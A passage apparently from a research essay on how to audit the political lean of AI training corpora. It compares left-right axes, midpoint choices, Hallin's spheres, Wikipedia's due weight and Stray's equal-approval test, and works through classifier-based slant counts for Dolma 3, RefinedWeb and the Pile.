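RILE applies the same categories across countries and decades. MZES's *The Left-Right Ideology*, a project description from a research centre in Mannheim, argues that this is its weakness, since party competition keeps changing what left and right mean. Flentje, König and Marbach (2017), in *Assessing the validity of the Manifesto Common Space Scores*, note that RILE scores show parties implausibly leapfrogging one another from election to election. Coding error may explain some of this. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* found serious misclassification in an experiment with trained coders, and nearly all programmes have had only one coder.

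Jahn, Düpont and Rachuj (2018) describe a compromise that combines a fixed core of issues taken from political theory with others that align with it only in a particular country and period. An auditor could use the core to compare corpora in different languages and the full set of issues within each language. The auditor would also have to judge which issues align with the core and when.

### One scale for each issue

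An auditor can also avoid general axes and count, for each issue, the documents that support a policy and those that oppose it. The Chapel Hill codebook has separate scales for redistribution, immigration, trade, religion and other issues, and Ceron and colleagues covered eight policy issues. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose one standard survey question for each of 20 American controversies and called the sides "for" and "against".

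When each issue has its own scale, the wording of the question defines the scale, which makes it easy to check. How well a scale works across countries depends on the issue. Pensions are controversial in many countries, while gun control is a far bigger issue in the United States than in most of Europe. Issues also disappear over time, as the currency disputes of the nineteenth century did. Separate scales don't show which views tend to go together or which issues people care about most.

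Combining the issue scores into a total brings back the difficulties with "left" and "right". *Issue Orientation and its indicator variables*, from the ICPP project comparing parties around the world, generally scored support for more government activity as left-wing, an assignment its author calls arbitrary. Taken literally, that rule would put a party that wanted more police surveillance on the left. Ceron and colleagues count free markets as right and an open foreign policy, which they define to include trade, as left, so an editorial for free trade could score on both sides.

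### How many dimensions political opinion has

If people's views on one issue predicted their views on all the others, the choice of axis would hardly matter. The US Congress comes closest to this pattern. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, found one predominant dimension in votes from 1789 to 1985, with a second that was significant only at times. Everson and colleagues report that some scholars find this implausible because Congress deals with issues as varied as defence and climate policy, but rival methods give similar scores.

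European parties' positions don't fit on a single political axis. Rovny and colleagues found that by 2024 parties' economic positions had essentially no correlation with their positions on European integration. Their positions on immigration and European integration correlated at 0.53, up from 0.31 in 2014.

Ordinary people's views fit a single liberal-conservative axis less well than politicians' do. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of the 20 issues each, and looked for the directions along which the answers varied most. The first ran from liberal to conservative, but answers varied almost as much along the second, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty aligned more closely with the second than the first. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers.

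These results are weaker evidence against a single axis than they seem. Every participant left 16 issues unanswered, and such gaps can make opinions look less connected than they are. Even fairly consistent people often give mixed answers. If everyone took their own side's position 80% of the time, independently on each issue, only 41% would give four answers on the same side. After Stray and colleagues coded each position as liberal or conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive.

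The evidence from other countries is harder to fit on a single left-right axis. World Values Survey interviews, held in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014, covered three cultural attitudes (to sexual morality, immigration and women's work) and two economic ones (to welfare and state ownership). For all six cultural-economic pairs, the average correlation between right-wing positions within nations was slightly negative. Right-wing cultural views went with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58% of nations, depending on the pair, and with right-wing economic views in only 7% to 21%. The rest showed no clear relation.

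Americans who follow politics closely are the most likely to hold consistently left-wing or right-wing views. People who write about politics are probably more engaged than average, so American political text may fit a single left-right axis better than American public opinion does. This is a reasonable argument for using a single axis to audit an English-language corpus of mostly American writing, but a poor argument for using one to audit a multilingual corpus.

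### Disputes that fit no party axis

Some disputes fall outside the usual axes. RILE scores support for the military and for peace, but it treats views for and against European integration as neutral. In a separate Chapel Hill Expert Survey (2023), run after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made new questions urgent, 217 political scientists placed 274 parties on policies related to the war. An auditor who uses only an economic axis cannot place an essay about sending tanks to Kyiv.

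Religion fits a little better, because views on abortion or marriage often follow from it. But a scale for the role of religious principles in politics runs from secular to religious, so it cannot represent a dispute between two religions. A corpus could be balanced on that scale even if all its religious documents were Christian.

Technology may be the topic that fits a left-right scale worst. RILE treats support for technology and infrastructure as neither left nor right, which is sensible for promises of faster broadband. But disputes about encryption often set civil-liberties campaigners against police and security ministers, with people from the left and right on each side. A left-to-right ratio would not show whether a corpus favours the police in these disputes.

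Surveys also take time to add scales for new disputes. In 2024, the Chapel Hill survey included questions about limits on executive power and judicial independence for the first time. It found that Conservative parties supported both less than Christian Democratic parties did, although the two party families belong to the mainstream right.

### Reporting several axes

Audits don't have to be arbitrary, even though anyone can get the desired verdict by choosing the right axis, because an auditor can report more than one. Publishing 1.5, 0.75 and 3.0 together prevents either side from presenting its preferred number as the whole result. It also shows where the corpus is uneven, which the pooled figure hides. If the documents are even on every issue, they are also even when pooled, but they can be even when pooled without being even on every issue.

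Someone still has to decide which axes to report and how finely to divide them. The economic documents could be balanced overall but lopsided on trade. With 40 axes, a corpus will almost certainly lean one way on some and the other way on others, and partisans can again quote the ones they like. Settling on a list before counting helps, though people can still object to the list.

Measuring each axis separately can also miss combinations of views. If half of a corpus is left-wing on both economic and social questions and the other half is right-wing on both, the corpus is balanced on each axis but contains no libertarian writing. An auditor would have to count the documents in all four combinations to notice the gap, and 20 two-sided issues produce more than a million combinations.

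Several ratios together also don't show whether the example corpus leans left overall, because someone has to decide how much a document about taxes matters compared with one about abortion. A tax agency buying a model could decide this based on how it will use the model, but the builder of a general-purpose corpus has no single use to base the decision on.

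## Setting the midpoint and deciding which views count as mainstream

An axis orders documents from left to right, but an auditor still has to choose the midpoint and decide which views to count. Two people can agree on the order of every document in the example corpus but still disagree about which way the corpus leans.

### Five candidate midpoints

Auditors can base a midpoint on numerical parity, the median voter, the main parties, experts, or raters from opposing camps.

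Under numerical parity, a corpus is balanced when it has as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. This standard requires no polls, but it defines only the ratio, so the auditor still has to get the dividing line between left and right from somewhere else. The corpus's median document can't serve as that line, because every corpus would then count as balanced, even one made up entirely of a single party's press releases.

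The median voter has as many voters to the left as to the right. A party can't move this midpoint just by becoming more extreme. But the auditor has to pick one electorate, and a web corpus contains text from many. The median voter also gives odd results on yes-or-no questions. Gallup has found majority support for the death penalty among Americans for decades, as Schaul (2026) notes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post test of chatbots. The median American is therefore a supporter, so an essay in favour of executions would sit at the midpoint, and an article that gave both cases equal space would lean left.

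The choice of comparison group can also change how moderate a model looks. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American legislators, judges and voters. For the comparison with voters, the researchers told the models to answer survey questions as if they were US voters, then compared their answers with those of people in a 60,000-person survey from 2022. Every model landed on the Democratic side of the resulting scale, and the models looked less moderate than they had next to legislators and judges. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 on that scale and strong Democrats about −3, so the point halfway between them is +0.6. A score of +0.3 would therefore be right of zero but left of the halfway point.

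The middle between the main parties is easy to find where two parties dominate and both produce plenty of text. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments by their use of phrases that were more common among Democrats or among Republicans in Congress in 2021. Authors with an average score below zero counted as liberal-leaning, and those with an average above zero counted as conservative-leaning. The 59.4% of authors who counted as neutral wrote only 17.9% of the comments. Because "neutral" here means not sounding like either party in Congress, an anarchist's comments might also count as neutral.

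Experts can place texts or parties on a scale, as they do in the Chapel Hill surveys, but their sense of the centre varies by country. An auditor can instead treat expert consensus on an issue as the neutral position, which works best for factual questions. Criminologists can estimate whether executions deter murder, but their estimates don't settle how much retribution should matter.

Some auditors use a language model to label the documents, which may set a midpoint that nobody chose. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. An auditor who relied on such labels would overstate the left's share of a corpus.

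### Moving the line in the example corpus

Suppose an auditor scores each document in the example corpus on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Of the 36,000 left-leaning documents, 6,000 fall between −1 and 0, and of the 24,000 right-leaning documents, 4,000 fall between 0 and +1. The country's main left-wing party is at −6 and its main right-wing party is at +4.

| Midpoint (invented figures) | Position | Left | Right | Ratio |
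|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 0 | 36,000 | 24,000 | 1.5 |
| Halfway between parties at −6 and +4 | −1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| Halfway between parties at −6 and +8 | +1 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 |

With 38% of adults on the left and 42% on the right, the median adult is one of the 20% who lean neither way, so a midpoint based on the median adult stays near zero. A midpoint halfway between the parties is −1, so the 6,000 mildly left documents count as right-leaning and the corpus is evenly split. If the right-wing party then moves from +4 to +8, this midpoint moves to +1, and the same corpus has twice as many documents that count as left-leaning as right-leaning.

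If the midpoint is set between the parties' platforms, one party can make everybody else's writing look partisan by changing its own platform. A fixed midpoint avoids this but becomes outdated if voters' views change.

The auditor could also set aside everything between −1 and +1 as neutral. That leaves 30,000 left-leaning and 20,000 right-leaning documents, a ratio of 1.5. Mild documents no longer switch sides when the midpoint moves slightly, but someone still has to decide how wide the neutral band should be.

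### Hallin's spheres and the Overton window

A midpoint matters only for the documents that an auditor counts. In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book about American news coverage of Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin offered a way to think about which views get a hearing. According to the *Los Angeles Times* review of the book, Hallin analysed the New York Times from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of network television news from 1965 to 1973, and showed that the media had been "remarkably docile".

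In PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), Jay Rosen explains Hallin's model as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, which contains beliefs that everyone supposedly shares, such as that Lincoln was a great president. Journalists see no need to present the other side of these beliefs. The ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and here journalists try to be balanced. Outside the doughnut is the sphere of deviance, which contains views that journalists ignore or condemn.

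A corpus audit can draw the same boundaries unintentionally. It may treat documents that express consensus beliefs as non-political and leave them out of the count, and a curator may have already removed deviant documents as fringe. The left-to-right ratio then covers only the views between consensus and deviance. A monarchist or a revolutionary socialist would have good reason to find the corpus biased, even if the ratio were exactly 1.

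The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies a politician can support without seeming too extreme to voters. It depends on what the public will accept, whereas Hallin's boundaries depend on what journalists treat as debatable, so the two can differ. Rosen quotes the blogger Atrios, who recalled that most Americans thought Bill Clinton should neither resign nor be impeached, yet the media treated this view as fringe.

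A curator who follows the public instead of the press, as that example suggests, can't assume that web text shows what the public thinks. In a reply to Rosen, Hallin doubted that internet opinion is closer to real public opinion than the mainstream media are. Hallin also cited Tocqueville's warning that public opinion may restrict free thought in America more than control from above does.

### How single-payer health care moved

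In January 2009, Rosen wrote that supporters of single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, would probably never see their view reflected in the news. Rosen also said that presidential candidates can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it, as Bernie Sanders later did with single-payer in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. By 2026, Schaul was scoring support for single-payer as an ordinary left-leaning answer, alongside support for higher taxes on the wealthy.

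Suppose that 3,000 of the 12,000 left-leaning economic documents in the example corpus argue for single-payer. An auditor who followed the news media's boundaries in 2009 would have left them out and counted 9,000 left-leaning economic documents against 16,000 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 0.56. An auditor who did the same in 2026 would include them, and the ratio would be 0.75. The ratio for the whole corpus would rise from 1.38 to 1.5, so the corpus would seem to have moved left even though its documents were the same.

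Rosen was describing news coverage, so an auditor who relied on opinion polls might have counted single-payer as mainstream in 2009 too. A curator's mistake would also have been harder to undo than an auditor's. The auditor could count again in 2026, but if a curator had deleted the 3,000 documents as fringe, a model trained on the corpus could not have learned from them.

### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

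Wikipedia's editors face the same problem, and their neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent fairly and proportionately "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources". Under the principle of due weight, each view gets space according to its prominence in those sources, regardless of how many people hold it. A belief shared by a third of the population may get one sentence if few reliable sources defend it.

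Editors can check sources much more easily than they can poll the public, and the rule spares them from giving equal space to the claim that the earth is flat. But Sanger, in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, objects that informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. On this view, editors decide which side an article will favour when they settle those questions. Sanger thinks they have favoured an outlook that is "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive".

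One of Sanger's examples is the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Sanger writes that early in the pandemic, editors kept the theory out of some articles and called it a conspiracy theory in others, although by 2021 scientists were discussing it seriously. Due weight can therefore lag behind a debate, but following published sources always involves some delay, and most fringe theories never become respectable.

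Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every fringe view and that neutrality depends on scope. An encyclopedia of American politics can take a right to own guns for granted in a way that one of British politics can't. The dispute is therefore over who sets the limit. Due weight is easier to defend on questions of fact, where people can check a source's record, than on questions of value. For example, a newspaper that accurately reports the number of executions has no special authority on whether they are just.

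### Stray's equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes letting the people on each side of a dispute judge neutrality. The idea builds on a version of Wikipedia's policy that asks whether all the major participants could agree that an article presents their views accurately. Stray applies it to the answers of AI systems:

1. Identify the sides of a controversy.
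2. Show people on each side a possible answer, and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others.
3. Look for answers that the same percentage of each side approves.
4. Among these, choose the one with the highest approval.

If 80% of the left and 30% of the right approve of one answer, 55% of each approve of a second, and 20% of each approve of a third, the second is the most neutral because both sides approve of it equally and more than they approve of the third. This measure doesn't require locating the centre of a scale or having sides of equal size. A neutral answer can also change people's opinions. Stray argues that a system trained never to change anyone's mind might hide good arguments or even lie.

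Stray's test would need some adaptation for a corpus, because a newspaper column that argues for one side would fail it but shouldn't be excluded for that reason. An auditor could show people from each side a sample of everything the corpus contains on an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their case. This could reveal that a camp has half of the documents but only its worst arguments, which a ratio would not show.

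Approval may be low whatever the answer. People see even careful coverage of a bitter dispute as biased, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

Choosing the sides is a bigger problem. Stray wants to include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Suppose an auditor adds a third group, and no more than 10% of its members would approve of any answer that the others can accept. The second answer in the example might then win approval from 55%, 55% and 10% of the three groups. If approval rates must be equal, that answer loses to one that only 10% of each group likes, so adding one group that is hard to please can change the result for everyone.

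Stray says that deciding which groups are significant may be the hardest part of the proposal and is also a vulnerability. Someone could plant text in the training data to make a position look more popular than it is, and a curator who used the corpus itself to find the significant groups would be especially exposed.

### How Americans of both parties rate models

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge slant directly. They put 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship to 24 models from eight companies. Participants then compared pairs of anonymised answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

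Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven companies. Raters perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

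People rated one answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning. It argued for abolishing the death penalty and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, raters found the answers less slanted and better. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that American states disagree.

The researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Raters saw a left-leaning slant in every major model except Gemini, and most of all in Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even those slanted their own way.

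In 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to newer models, but a reporter, rather than the public, scored the answers. Schaul found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in the rest. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, so its percentages probably overstate how one-sided the models are in ordinary use.

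The Post test also shows that whether a model is judged one-sided depends on which views count as a side. One question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A scorer who treats conquest as the right-wing position will mark the other models as one-sided, even though many conservatives would agree with those models.

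### Choosing the groups and the raters

Cross-party agreement has a mathematical advantage. If Democrats and Republicans both rate an answer as left-leaning, their average is left-leaning however many of each are in the sample. If they disagree, the sample's party mix can determine which way the average leans. Suppose Republicans rate an answer at −0.3 (left), Democrats at +0.2 (right) and independents at 0. A sample of 40% Republicans, 40% Democrats and 20% independents averages −0.04, while one of 30% Republicans, 50% Democrats and 20% independents averages +0.01.

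Disagreements of this kind are common. In *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, Jessee (2020) modelled how Americans place political figures and institutions on an ideological scale. According to PoliSciData's summary, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about where Republican politicians stand but differed strongly over Democratic politicians and the Supreme Court. Most of the variation came from real differences in perception rather than different uses of the scale. An auditor therefore can't remove the disagreement just by rescaling each person's ratings.

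Agreement between two groups also doesn't show that people outside them would agree. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Republicans and Democrats could agree on the most neutral answer even if neither side in the dispute accepted it.

Raters from the two main parties may also reproduce Hallin's boundaries. If raters from both parties take a belief for granted, they are unlikely to notice when a text assumes it. In an interview with Harrison, Hall warned that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

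Letting both sides judge therefore removes one contestable choice, the exact position of the centre, but makes the choice of groups more important. This can still be an improvement, because opponents may find it easier to agree on which groups should judge than on where the centre lies. If an auditor publishes each group's ratings separately, readers can also work out the result for a different mix of groups, though not for one that includes a group the auditor never asked.

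## Measuring the political content of a corpus

After choosing an axis and a midpoint, an auditor still has to classify the documents. Few audits cover pretraining data, and the most detailed is by Ceron and colleagues, who needed about 24 hours on one large graphics processor to classify 100,000 documents. At that speed, a single processor would take 86 years to classify the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, so the team had language models label samples instead.

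The study covers six collections. Four belong to Olmo 3: its main pretraining set (Dolma 3), its midtraining set (Dolmino 3), its fine-tuning data, and its preference-training data. The other two are RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile, used to train Pythia. An earlier version of the study used a different classifier and the data for Olmo 2, the previous model in the series.

### Drawing the sample

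Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection even when the total is unknown. To draw 200,000 documents, for example, a program starts with the first 200,000 it reads. It then adds each later document with probability 200,000/*n*, where *n* is the document's position in the corpus, replacing a random document in the sample. To check whether samples of this size were large enough, the researchers drew 100,000 documents from Olmo 2's pretraining set and then 200,000. The left-leaning share was 4.1% in the smaller sample and 4.3% in the larger one, and the right-leaning share was 1.5% and 1.6%.

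They also left out the computer code sections of each collection, but some code and mathematics remained. When they sorted 30,000 documents labelled neutral into topics, 1,579 fell into a cluster about Python lists and 1,550 into one about arithmetic. Removing such text raises the share of political text without changing the left-to-right ratio, so a published share means little unless the auditor also says what was removed.

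### Labelling documents left, right or neutral

The classifier is a language model prompted to label each document left, neutral or right, considering its partisan vocabulary, its policy positions, and which aspects of a subject it emphasises or omits. The prompt defines left as a clear bias toward Democratic or progressive viewpoints and right as a clear bias toward Republican or conservative ones, so the midpoint is that of American politics. One of the prompt's examples of left-leaning vocabulary is "estate tax", the legal name of the tax that many conservatives call the "death tax".

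The neutral label covers both text about politics that takes no side and text unrelated to politics, so the audit cannot distinguish a corpus full of even-handed political reporting from one with no political reporting. Most neutral documents seem to be unrelated to politics, since only 658 of the 30,000 fell into a cluster about government and elections.

Ceron and colleagues tested possible classifiers on 4,434 articles from 94 of the most visited American news sites of 2019. Two annotators with relevant postgraduate degrees had rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third person had settled disagreements. Ratings up to 3 counted as left, 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral, and 5 or more as right.

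The researchers tried 14 prompts on five language models and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot for some models. Llama 3.3, for example, scored from 0.51 to 0.72 depending on the prompt. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task reached only 0.50 and 0.59. The final classifier combined Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both of which anyone can download and run.

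### The ratios

All six collections had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining sets, and 4.46 and 6.28 in the two post-training sets. Left- and right-leaning documents together made up about 6% of Dolma 3, 5.8% of the main Olmo 2 pretraining set, and about 2% of each Olmo 2 post-training set.

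The higher post-training ratios need careful interpretation because one of the most common topics among the slanted fine-tuning documents had "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect" among its main words. This suggests that many of these documents are chatbot answers that decline to repeat a stereotype. People would disagree about whether such answers are left-wing or just polite.

Ceron and colleagues say their figures are not an argument for equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. The ratios describe what the collections contain, and a reader needs a curation target to judge whether any of them is too high.

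The ratios also compare numbers of documents, while a model learns from tokens. If left-leaning documents averaged 800 tokens and right-leaning ones 1,200, Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 would fall to 1.18 in tokens.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of documents labelled left that are left-leaning, and recall is the share of left-leaning documents that the classifier finds. On the news articles, Gemma alone had a precision of 0.87 for both sides, but its recall was 0.50 for left-leaning articles and 0.68 for right-leaning ones. Qwen alone had a similar gap in recall, with 0.51 for left-leaning articles and 0.73 for right-leaning ones. Both models labelled most of the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral. Some of these may have been mild articles that the annotators had rated 3, just inside the left-leaning range.

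Unequal recall can hide much of a real imbalance. A classifier with Gemma's recall and no other faults would find 18,072 of the 36,000 left-leaning documents in the example corpus and 16,344 of the 24,000 right-leaning ones. The measured left-to-right ratio would be 1.11, when the true ratio is 1.5.

The usual correction multiplies each count by precision, to remove false alarms, and divides by recall, to add back the documents the classifier missed. In Dolma 3, the combined classifier labelled 18,196 documents left and 10,260 right, a ratio of 1.77. Correcting with the precision and recall from the news articles raises the ratio to 2.34. Ceron and colleagues also had a small validation set of web documents, and correcting with its precision and recall gives 2.22.

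| Dolma 3, left-to-right ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| As counted | 1.77 |
| 95% interval from sampling error alone | 1.73 to 1.82 |
| Corrected with the news validation figures | 2.34 |
| Corrected with the web validation figures | 2.22 |

The sampling interval assumes that documents are independent, which isn't quite true because many come from the same sites. It is also far too narrow to include either corrected figure. An audit that reports only sampling error will therefore make its result look much more certain than it is.

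The same correction lowers the ratio for Olmo 2's pretraining set from 2.75 to 2.49. Llama 3.1, the classifier in that version of the study, labeled 12,790 documents left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning. It had equal recall for both sides but lower precision for left (0.65) than for right (0.72). The corrected ratios for the two generations of Olmo are much closer together than the raw ones. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent change between generations came from the classifier rather than the text.

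### Why the correction is unsafe

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the corpus as on the validation set, which can't be true for Dolma 3. The classifier wrongly gave a political lean to about 14% of the neutral news articles. The great majority of documents in Dolma 3 are neutral, so at that rate it would have labelled far more of the sample as slanted than the 6% it did. The error rate is probably lower on Dolma 3 because neutral news articles are often about politics, which makes them hard to classify, while neutral web pages are more likely to be recipes or product descriptions.

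The rate of false alarms in Dolma 3 is unknown, and even a low one could matter. If neutral documents wrongly labelled as slanted made up 1% of the sample, there would be roughly 4,700 of them, about a sixth of all the documents labelled left or right. Removing them would lower the left-to-right ratio to 1.3 if the classifier had labelled them all left, or raise it to 3.3 if it had labelled them all right. The true ratio is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but neither validation set shows where.

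The web validation set comes from the right kind of text, but Ceron and colleagues included only documents whose positions on policy issues all pointed the same way. They left out neutral documents because a text that takes no position on any of the listed issues may still have an ideology. Precision on this set therefore reflects only confusion between left and right, not neutral documents mislabeled as left or right. The set also excludes documents with mixed views, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

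Recall may not carry over either, because political language differs between kinds of text. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports that models trained on speeches in Congress transfer poorly to television news. A classifier that misses half of the left-leaning articles on major news sites might miss fewer on blogs, where writers tend to be blunter. In the Olmo 2 data, blogs supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones, so better recall on blogs would raise the right-leaning count more than the left-leaning one.

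### Counting support and opposition on each issue

Ceron and colleagues also classified the stance that slanted documents take on eight policy issues. The stance score for each issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 (all oppose) to +1 (all support). The score excludes documents that take no position on the issue.

| Policy | RefinedWeb: support / oppose | Score | The Pile: support / oppose | Score |
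|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 / 217 | +0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 / 641 | +0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | +0.36 | 971 / 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | +0.21 | 792 / 559 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
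| Restrictive financial policy | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

"Liberal society" means civil rights, gender equality and protections for minorities, and "liberal economic policy" means free markets and deregulation. Both collections are nearly even on migration, but documents that favour stronger environmental protection outnumber those against it by more than three to one. RefinedWeb's migration score is based on 514 documents, so its sampling error is about ±0.09 and the collection might be exactly even on migration.

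Two people labelled 200 web documents by hand to validate these stances. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 depending on the issue. A kappa of 0.48 is only moderate, and a classifier can hardly be more reliable than the labels used to judge it. The labels were also sparse, with only 26 of the 200 documents taking a side on the issue that came up least. Qwen 3.6 averaged 0.77 precision and 0.88 recall, and its precision was lowest on law and order, at 0.69.

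### The correlation between corpora and models

The researchers then compared the stances in the text with those of the models. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They rephrased each statement in several ways and combined each version with 12 different instructions. They asked for 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance was zero if it agreed and disagreed equally often.

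Across the eight issues, the stances in the training data correlated with those of the models at 0.88 on average. This is a strong association, but eight is a small sample. For a single correlation of 0.88 with eight data points, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The questions and the documents also covered somewhat different subjects. On foreign policy, the questions were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about topics such as the Middle East, Ukraine and American trade.

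The correlation also can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus, because the corpora are so alike. The scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so a model whose stances correlated at 0.88 with the Pile would correlate at 0.84 or more with RefinedWeb, even if it had never trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation doesn't mean that a model leans as far as its corpus does either, since adding the same amount to every stance score would leave the correlation unchanged. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish causation, which requires experiments that change the training data.

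### Labels inherited from the outlet

Giving every document the political label of the site that published it takes much less work. Ceron and colleagues used this method as a cross-check. They labelled an outlet left-leaning if the annotators had rated more of its articles left than right, and right-leaning if the reverse was true. They then looked for the resulting 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets among the web addresses in the pretraining sets. To avoid overstating their certainty, they calculated intervals by resampling whole websites rather than single documents.

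A list with 74 left-leaning outlets will match more left-leaning text in almost any corpus. To compensate, the earlier version of the study gave more weight to each document from a right-leaning outlet. After this adjustment, left-leaning outlets still supplied 59.3% of the matched documents in Olmo 2's main pretraining set, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65.3% in Olmo 2's midtraining set. These shares, equivalent to left-to-right ratios of about 1.5 to 1.9, support the direction of the main result. The cross-check is not fully independent, though, because the outlet labels come from the same annotated articles that the researchers used to choose the classifier.

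Outlet labels are crude for individual documents. The annotators rated 60% of the 4,434 news articles neutral, but the outlet method would label all of them left or right. The method also does poorly on blogs, which were the largest source of political text in the Olmo 2 data. BlogSpot and WordPress host writers with all kinds of political views, so a single label for either site would be meaningless.

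Language models can also reduce the work of rating thousands of outlets. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sources and asked it to place them on a seven-point scale. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but it did not rate about two-thirds of the sources, mostly obscure or centrist ones. Among the sources that Media Bias/Fact Check put on the left, the correlation was only 0.12, so its ratings separated left from right but not the left from the far left. Human raters also disagree with each other. Media Bias/Fact Check puts *The Economist* in the centre and two similar services put it slightly to the left, while GPT-4 put it on the centre-right.

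### Searching for topics and court cases

Random sampling wastes effort if only 6% of documents are slanted. An auditor can instead search a corpus for particular subjects and classify only the results. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used for its T5 model. A language model labelled the documents while adopting several personas, so that the result would not depend on a single point of view. The researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to count as none, using a threshold that someone has to choose. These tests suit a claim of balance better than an ordinary significance test, which can miss a lean because the sample is small.

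C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was relatively balanced on economic topics. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found about three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour in both RefinedWeb and the Pile. C4 and RefinedWeb both come from Common Crawl, so the disagreement may be due more to the choice of topics and the labelling method than to the text.

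The search terms can introduce their own slant. *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology* (2020) tested keywords that experts had chosen to find tweets on social topics around the 2016 US election. About 75% of the keywords were more typical of one political side. An auditor who searches for "death tax" will mostly find text by opponents of the estate tax. Pooling keywords from experts with different views should reduce this slant.

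Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, searched five pretraining corpora for documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the search terms included "capital punishment" and the names of the parties. This search found 206 documents in Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the early OLMo models. Llama 3 then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the researchers averaged the scores. They also scored 80 documents by hand, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.68. The results were stable when they repeatedly left out a fifth of the documents.

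Survey data exist for the same questions as the court cases, so Xu and colleagues could compare eight models with the public as well as with the corpora. Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, and most models had no significant correlation with public opinion. However, Llama 3 70B's correlations with its likely training corpus (0.53) and with Democratic voters (0.48) did not differ significantly in a test for related correlations.

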